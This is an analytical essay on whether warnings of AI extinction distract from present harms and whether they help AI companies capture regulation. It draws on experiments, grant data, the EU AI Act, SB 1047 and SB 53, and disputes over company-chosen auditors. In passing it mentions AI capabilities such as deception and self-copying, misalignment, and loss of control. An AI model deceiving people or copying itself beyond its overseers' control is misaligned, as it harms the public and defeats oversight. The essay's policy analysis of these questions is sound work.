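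They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. That example shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it, but it is little evidence of how companies treat harms that attract less publicity, such as an unfair decision about a loan. Their stronger point is that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people may demand more of it.

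In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive. He thus used other dangers as a reason to reject a bill against catastrophe, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued at the height of the alarm about extinction, also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

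Swoboda and colleagues also reject the final premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. But they concede that some distraction is possible when the dangers need different remedies. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination might make companies remove biased material from their training data, which could do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". This is a fair verdict on the public case for it, since its supporters have seldom offered evidence. But the formal version demands more than it needs to, because it lists four effects together when a critic of extinction warnings needs only one of them to occur and divert attention. A few counterexamples from California and Washington can't rule that out elsewhere.

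One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper states his affiliation on its first page. The institute has an obvious interest in the paper's conclusion, but readers can check the premises. The choice of examples deserves more suspicion, because bias there is harder to notice.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

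If warnings of extinction distract individual people, those who read them should become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

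The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

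With so many questions, some results will look meaningful by chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
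|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
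| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Readers did not come to think it less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment they came to think it more capable. They may have thought worse of AI in general after reading bad news about it.

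Only one result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have a smaller impact if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold, which is not enough reason to ignore the result. A stronger reason to doubt it is that the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

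The impact question is also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of present harms, even though the question asked them to suppose the outcome had happened. Anyone who took human extinction literally would presumably rate its impact far higher than that of biased software. Participants may have taken "impact" to mean something closer to "how much this matters to me".

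The paper's title is a little stronger than its findings. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but an effect could have been too small or too slow for their experiments to detect. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has been reading such headlines for years. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry about all of them without having to choose which one to read about, give money to or raise with a politician.

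For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and the least compelling in each set. The messages came from a pool of 18, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

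The low score makes it less likely that warnings of extinction crowd out people's other concerns, since people found a message about their jobs more compelling. But people may not act on the message they choose in a survey. People in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected that fear with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The summary also overstates the result by calling existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", since it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

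Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public against the risks of AI, including extinction. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children because those subjects can build support for rules that would also reduce the larger dangers. If campaigners follow this advice, fear of extinction will lead them to say more about present harms. People who have worked on those harms for years may dislike seeing them used to recruit support for another cause.

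### Searches, news and grants

Researchers can also check without experiments whether attention and money moved away from present harms when the warnings of extinction began. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald, who did this in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance, felt closer to the people worried about existential risk, and admitted that each piece of evidence was weak on its own.

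Google searches for prominent critics of AI's present harms, and for the organisations they work for, mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, but a new chatbot or a lawsuit could easily have done so.

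Grants are better evidence of whether the warnings distract from present harms, because money a foundation gives to one cause can't go to another. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings of extinction, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on the present effects of AI.

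These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding. They can't show what the organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, because interest in all areas of AI was growing. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so a slower change in their priorities would not have appeared in the figures by the end of 2023.

Later search data support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters and the international meetings that followed. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Reports of a present harm led people to look up regulation, which years of warnings about extinction had not done.

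Anthis and colleagues studied how people discuss AI, using millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. Existential risk was one of many subjects, alongside bias, misinformation, hate speech, mental health and job losses. They also interviewed 57 people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Interviewees still raised racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies after the alarm about extinction had begun. One said that he "switch[es] off completely" at words such as "catastrophic". The study maps the subjects that people connect with AI but does not measure whether attention to one reduced attention to another. To measure that, researchers would need to count the coverage of each subject over time and compare it with what was happening in the world.

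### Why agendas and budgets can change when opinions do not

A government can neglect a problem even if the public is as worried about it as ever. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors, all working on present harms such as discrimination and fraud. Ministers then read about extinction and want four inspectors to work on catastrophic risks. If the budget is fixed, only six are left for present harms, although nobody has changed their mind about discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect such a shift in resources.

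If parliament instead responds to the alarm by funding 15 inspectors, 11 remain for present harms. That is one more than before, but their share of the total has fallen from 100 per cent to 73. It matters which figure a study reports, because critics can cite the lower share as evidence of distraction while defenders cite the extra inspector as a gain.

Ministers may also pay more attention to eminent scientists and executives than to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that when voters don't rank an issue among the most important, elites and institutions largely determine policy. Their survey in five countries found that people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. So officials' and politicians' attention matters most for AI policy, and none of these experiments tested them as a group.

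The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 shows how warnings of extinction can distract from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. A summit has room for only a few roundtables, so this is better evidence of distraction than any opinion poll. The organisers replied that countries and existing international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than habitat loss. Without the warnings, there would quite possibly have been no summit, and so no roundtable on human rights.

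### The von der Leyen speech and the EU AI Act

Kayser-Bril's chief example of distraction is the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. When the European Commission listed the risks of AI in 2021, it did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later, she praised the "voluntary rules" that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

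The speech is good evidence that the companies' language had reached the top of the Commission, but much weaker evidence that it caused what came later. Between 2021 and 2023 ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and Hinton left Google to warn about AI, so von der Leyen had other reasons to take the danger more seriously. Fear of extinction is also an odd reason to weaken a law on AI. If it did weaken the law, there should be signs that officials strengthened the rules for the most powerful models while neglecting ordinary uses, or trusted the companies to deal with the danger voluntarily.

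The EU's 2024 AI Act doesn't fit this pattern well. Makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, so the Act does address large-scale dangers with binding rules. But most of it concerns other matters. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes it as a law that deals with present harms "rather than speculative future risks" and credits scholars who study those harms with influencing it. The article also claims that predictions of doom shift governments' attention towards speculative dangers. Both statements could be true of different governments, but the article compares three manifestos and does not test how any of them affected a law.

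The EU later weakened the Act. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules deal mostly with present harms, so people who face discrimination must wait longer for protection, as the distraction argument would predict. But the same package also addresses present harms by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

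The delay became law in July 2026, almost three years after the speech. Kayser-Bril's "few months" must refer to something earlier, but he does not say what. Other causes could have contributed over those three years, including lobbying by companies and the fear of falling behind the United States and China. The Commission has also proposed to relax EU rules on corporate sustainability reports, where warnings of an AI takeover played no part. A general wish to reduce the burden on business would explain both changes.

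To show that talk of extinction weakened the Act, someone would have to trace its influence on particular decisions. Drafts from before and after the speech would show which protections disappeared. Minutes and letters might show whether officials cited the larger danger as a reason to postpone dealing with the smaller ones, or spent time on it that they had set aside for something else. Kayser-Bril offers an order of events, which makes his explanation possible but no more likely than the others.

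### What the largest companies say about their risks

Warnings of extinction do not appear to have taken over the agendas of large companies, judging by what they publish. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest, 41 per cent acknowledged discrimination, 29 per cent fraud and scams, and 26 per cent the loss of privacy. Only 4 per cent acknowledged dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or self-copying that could enable an AI to cause mass harm, and 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk.

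The contrast is just as strong among companies that develop general-purpose AI. Of the 13 in the top 100, which include Alphabet and Meta, 11 acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI acts against human goals. In their official documents, these companies did not obscure present harms with predictions of catastrophe.

The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, though, because neither was a listed company when the researchers chose it in December 2025. Kayser-Bril's charge is mainly about companies like these. A company might also write about discrimination in its annual report, which few people read, while its chief executive talks about extinction on television.

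A company may also acknowledge a risk, such as bias, but do very little about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure addressed. Saeri and colleagues therefore could not compare what companies do about discrimination with what they do about dangerous capabilities.

The documents do not support a simple contrast between present and future harms. Thirty-five per cent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, some of which could be catastrophic. Only 3 per cent acknowledged inequality and unemployment, although the effect on jobs is among the public's main worries. None acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. Experts in a related survey ranked this among the most severe risks, and critics of present harms have long complained about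 it. Talk of extinction can hardly explain these omissions, since the companies also say little about catastrophic dangers. Saeri and colleagues suggest instead that companies report the risks that threaten their own finances and neglect those that fall on everyone else.

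## Do warnings help companies write their own rules?

A politician who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone will ask what to do about it, and the companies that gave the warning have proposals ready. In late September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for safeguards, experts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be setting the terms of their own oversight (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Some critics go further and say this is why the companies give warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes this as the most popular of the cynical explanations but considers it clearly false.

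### Capture, Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often welcome regulation because it can keep new competitors out. Most people who talk about regulatory capture in AI have this in mind, according to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They define capture more broadly, as a policy going against the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades a government to adopt a rule that serves the public interest, or when its lobbying fails. Lobbying successfully for either a weaker or a stricter law can be capture.

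The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what is in the public interest. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals.

AI regulation may be especially open to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three reasons from Thomas Metcalf: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom work for the companies.

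Industry can also gain from a rule without deceiving anyone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and didn't need to know who profited from it. In 2023 Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, casting people who fear extinction as the Baptists.

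Yandle's alliance explains how a sincere campaign can serve a business, but the resulting law may still be a good one. The model also fits AI imperfectly, because the same person can be both the sincere campaigner and the one who profits. Amodei may fear AI as much as any campaigner does and still own shares in a company that would do well under the rules he proposes.

Warnings of extinction could help companies shape the rules in at least four ways:

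- Strict rules cost so much to follow that only large companies can afford them.
- Companies control the agenda, so officials discuss the dangers and remedies that suit them.
- Companies choose the auditors who check them.
- A weak rule that companies can live with blocks a stronger one.

Critics accuse AI companies of seeking strict rules to burden their rivals, or weak rules so that they are left alone. When a company opposes a strict law, it weakens the first accusation and may strengthen the second. Critics who allege only "regulatory capture", without saying which kind they mean, can treat either support or opposition as proof.

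### Costs that only large companies can bear

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork. That would be half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million a year, 1 per cent for a developer that takes in $500 million, and about 0.008 per cent for one that takes in $65 billion, slightly below Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects to mandatory audits because their cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies.

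If the law applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing and gain a small advantage over the largest companies. California's SB 53 uses that threshold for its main duties, and Illinois's SB 315 also exempts companies below a revenue threshold. A developer just above the threshold would still pay about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as the $65 billion company. But the threshold protects the small firms that critics usually worry about, which makes the accusation much weaker.

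Whether a rule covers young companies depends on its threshold. Townhall warns about a federal approval process based on model size. A young company can train a large model with investors' money before earning any revenue, so this process would apply to it. A revenue threshold would exempt the same company even if its model were dangerous.

Some rules also favour certain companies regardless of the cost of compliance. If developers had to control who uses their models, a company could not comply while letting anyone download them. Meta makes more than $60 billion a year in profit and could easily pay for audits, but under such a rule it would have to stop releasing open models.

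Evidence from other industries gives the charge some support. The investment newsletter *Companies don’t always oppose regulation* describes a study by the economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger of lobbying by US businesses between 1999 and 2020. In about two thirds of the lobbying reports that clearly took a side, the business supported the regulation. Larger companies and those with a larger market share were more supportive. The newsletter attributes this to the burden that regulation puts on smaller competitors. Large companies may also have more to lose from a scandal, or may already do what the rule requires.

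Technology companies may be an exception. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but it describes the industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. It argues that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead.

Following safety rules also costs frontier companies little compared with chips. Alexander has estimated that such rules add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, according to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to one of his essays. On a $1 billion training run, that would be at most $10 million to $20 million, which a company able to raise $1 billion could probably afford.

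### Altman's licences and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Two weeks later, the day after the extinction statement, an AI researcher argued in The Conversation that licensing would strengthen Google, OpenAI and Microsoft and hold back small competitors. The article quoted Mostaque, who called licences "a kinda moat", meaning a barrier against competitors.

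OpenAI had a plausible motive for wanting a licensing system. Researchers had published almost everything involved in building ChatGPT, so rivals could copy it. According to a memo apparently leaked from Google, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against competitors. Mostaque had his own interest in the question, because Stability AI was one of the smaller companies that licences might have held back.

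Within a week of the hearing, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. This would have protected small firms only while their models stayed below the threshold, so a firm that hoped to overtake OpenAI would eventually have needed a licence. Congress never created the agency, so the proposal led to no policy that anyone could call regulatory capture.

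OpenAI behaved differently towards a law that was already on its way. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act. In a paper it sent them in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought heavy legal duties. Eight days after asking the Senate for licences, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon added that it had no plans to leave.

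Someone can consistently want strict rules for superhuman systems and light ones for a writing program. But supporting a hypothetical licence placed no burden on OpenAI, while the Act threatened its existing products. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

Companies can also weaken a law without mentioning extinction. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former high-level French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. O's government connections are enough to explain Mistral's influence, which does not come from warnings of doom.

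### What the companies did about SB 1047

SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

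The companies that had warned of extinction were divided over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes in July. After legislators made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain.

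If these companies had used warnings to get strict rules, most of them would presumably have welcomed SB 1047. A critic can fairly reply that the bill would not have protected them from smaller competitors, because it exempted anyone who could not afford a $100 million training run. But that critic also concedes that the leading American safety bill of the time would have burdened the largest companies and not start-ups.

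SB 1047 is better evidence that companies prefer weaker rules. Anthropic wanted the state to act mainly after a catastrophe, rather than punish developers beforehand for poor precautions. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so detailed rules might require the wrong ones. That argument is reasonable, but penalties after a catastrophe would do little good if the catastrophe were human extinction. Legislators dropped a planned new regulator and limited the state's power to sue when no harm had yet occurred.

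OpenAI's preference for federal rules was less reassuring because there were none, and two years later the US government still relied on voluntary promises. A company can honestly believe that the federal government should act instead of a state, but opposing the state law leaves the company unregulated for as long as the federal government does nothing.

### David Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company builds. He compared AI to a real creature in a dark room, not a pile of clothes that a child mistakes for one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

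A week later Amodei pointed to the revenue threshold in SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups use Anthropic's models, so harming them would make no sense for the company. The exemption for companies below the threshold is a strong answer to the charge about start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic benefits from start-ups that build apps on Claude but not from those that train competing models.

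Sacks could have made a better case by pointing out that Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires, such as publishing its safety plans. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want laws that codify their existing practices, so that competitors have to match them while they need no further investment themselves. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this is capture only if the public ends up worse off. It is hard to argue that SB 53 blocked a stronger law, because the stronger bill had already been vetoed and without SB 53 California would have had neither.

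People who allege capture have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations, including statements by Andreessen and by Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta. Sacks's career as an investor gives him a possible motive for his complaint, but does not make it false.

### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues are among the few researchers who have asked people close to policymaking how the industry influences it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, most of them in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

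Most interviewees feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought developers were not yet seeking regulatory barriers because they still had to make their products commercially successful. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Another said that raising barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training runs cost a billion dollars.

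Experts named control of the agenda as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. They mentioned influence over academic research in ten interviews and companies' control of information in nine. One interviewee worried that company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, because officials start from what a company already does.

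Warnings of extinction had a small part in these accounts. When interviewees described companies telling stories to avoid rules, the clearest examples were about the race with China, harm to innovation and the benefits of open models. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images obscured military and police uses. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, also had military uses in mind when she made the distraction argument to the Associated Press in 2026.

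Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Seventeen interviews can show which channels of influence experts notice, but not how much those channels change laws. The interviews also took place before SB 1047 reached a vote.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader survey of methods. The researchers analysed news articles published around large international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The companies' techniques resemble those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles usefully record what companies do in public but miss much of what happens in private meetings. A pattern of influence also does not show that a policy would have been different without it.

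### Who chooses the auditors

Clark had written about the danger of regulatory capture before Sacks accused him of it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), he and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want from AI safety rules and license private regulators to oversee AI companies, which would pay for the oversight. Governments would need to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Hadfield and Clark warned that the regulators would be selling services to the companies and might help them cheat.

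Three years later, private oversight had become the main American response to alarm about AI. Conrad Stosz used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that tests models companies submit voluntarily. On 27 September 2026, the Associated Press paraphrased him as saying that the companies were not asking for more oversight from CAISI, but vowing to set their own auditing criteria and choose particular evaluators to grade them. In a direct quotation he is more cautious, calling it "a little ambiguous" what the promise of embedded evaluators means. Stosz works for Transluce, which has tested systems with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he knows the business and has a stake in it.

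His description fits that month's voluntary promises better than it fits the companies' proposals as a whole. In July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all suggested bodies that would set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models that were too dangerous, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say. OpenAI has also proposed that an independent third party audit large developers' compliance with safety requirements every year, though each developer would hire its own auditor.

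Two days after the Associated Press report, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The accord does not explain how auditors should carry out their checks, according to *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a РБК-Украина news report based on Reuters. President Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing".

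Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* puts Anthropic's payment to Accenture at $1 billion over five years, while Tom's Guide describes that sum as what each company expects to invest in AI safety over the same period. Either way, Accenture has a conflict of interest, because it could lose a business partner by writing a harsh report.

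Companies can also influence what an auditor publishes. According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, though the evaluators choose their methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed unpublished data. The researchers who wrote the report said their main conclusions had stayed the same. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for full independence, wide access and protection from retaliation.

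Some secrecy is necessary, since a report that explains how to exploit a model could help criminals. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that an independent security expert decide what to leave out and that the published version record any serious disagreement. Amodei has himself argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. Anthropic's right of approval is hard to reconcile with that position unless the company uses it only to protect secrets.

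Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two men said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

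California passed two relevant laws in 2026. SB 813 addresses private bodies that the state approves to verify AI systems. AB 1405 concerns auditors, and its original 2025 version provided for them to enrol with the state, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). Enrolment would let the public know who the auditors are, but a developer could still look for the most lenient one.

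Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that licensed AI verifiers would face the same pressure to please their clients as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its business elsewhere. The US government had certified those agencies too. Penalties may be too small to help. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of $745,000. If an AI company paid an auditor $20 million a year, losing that client would cost the auditor far more than such a fine.

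A government agency could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies, so that no developer could dismiss a strict auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead recommends making developers buy liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly. That would work well for ordinary damage but not for the largest disasters, because an insurer can lose no more than it has, and Anthropic told its investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

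Even an independent auditor has poor tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is often hard to tell from test results how a model behaves in other settings. Without an agreed test, auditors have to rely more on their own judgement, which makes it easier for a friendly auditor to be lenient.

That September, in remarks quoted by Townhall, Sacks again attacked the companies, accusing them of wanting to suspend competition law to "form a cartel" and denying that METR was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Amodei had indeed written that government involvement would help for antitrust reasons if companies discussed their pace. An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies if it bound everyone. But a voluntary slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI alone would give them little protection because rivals would catch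 up, and Townhall puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones.

In November Amodei moved further from self-policing. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), his principles for legislation would require tests by government agencies or by organisations they license, and would let the government block a model's training or release. Hot Air sees this as a way to install evaluators with close ties to Anthropic. Congress could reduce that danger by choosing government agencies to run the tests, or by barring licensed testers from taking money from the companies they test.

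### Would it be a foolish plan?

Alexander replies that if the supposed corporate plots were real, "they would be incredibly dumb". He also argues that independent experts are just as worried and that company leaders were worried before they had companies.

A few points support his judgement. Frightened people may demand more regulation, as Swoboda and colleagues pointed out, and the bans and speed limits under discussion would affect the largest developers first, as SB 1047 would have. A company that warns of extinction also creates a record of what it knew, which lawyers could use against it. If it only wanted to burden small rivals, it could ask for expensive rules on privacy or consumer protection without frightening anyone.

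Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the strategy was "genius". He thought the leading companies were citing safety to build a wall around themselves. But part of the wall he describes is reputation, because investors, chip makers and cloud companies prefer to deal with whoever looks safest. A company can gain that advantage without any regulation, so this part isn't regulatory capture.

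Alexander's objection is strongest against the charge that companies raise the alarm to impose costs on small rivals. It barely applies to the other three ways of shaping the rules, because none of them requires a plan to frighten people. A chief executive can give a sincere warning, find that governments now want to act, and then steer them towards the remedy that burdens the company least. The company can suggest topics for discussion, offer to hire an auditor and support a mild law, honestly believing each time that it is helping.

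Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and himself fears that AI could cause human extinction, thinks something like this is happening. He told the Associated Press that all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. He and Sacks both distrust the companies' proposals, but Sacks fears they will lead to too much regulation and Kokotajlo fears too little.

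People who want regulation because they fear extinction have particular reason to worry about weak rules. In a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he did not think these people had given much thought to how regulatory capture could hinder efforts to reduce the danger. A lenient auditor could certify a system that nobody can control, and officials who trusted the certificate would stop checking the system for risks.

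A federal law could do similar damage if Congress passed its parts in the wrong order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would override state AI laws and rely on tests for loss of control and self-improvement that do not exist yet. If the override came first, laws like SB 53 could lose their force years before the federal system could replace them. CAISI would develop the missing tests later, with the companies it was supposed to test.

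## Reassurance, inevitability and the race with China

A weak federal law that overrides the states would also suit companies and investors who have never warned of extinction. They benefit when the public is calm about AI, and they rely mainly on three stories.

| Story | What it would justify | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is invented | Selling AI under existing law | Chip makers, open-model companies, investors |
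| Nobody can stop the technology | Building it now and regulating only how people use it | Developers, and legislators who want to avoid a hard fight |
| Regulation would hand victory to China | Light rules and public money for American AI | American developers, their investors, politicians |

Many people tell more than one of these stories, although the stories partly contradict each other. For example, if nobody can stop AI, it is hard to see how American regulation could.

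### The calm of the largest companies

At the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who said explicitly that AI might threaten human existence. Most of the others dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". In 2018, Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, had called the idea of a murderous AI overlord overhyped. Huang told a writer for The New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation when a television interviewer asked him about extinction, but didn't answer the question. Pichai came closest to agreeing with Musk, telling 60 Minutes in April 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology it was developing.

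Established companies gain less from warnings of extinction than start-ups do. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers and cash, and new rules could cost them a lot.

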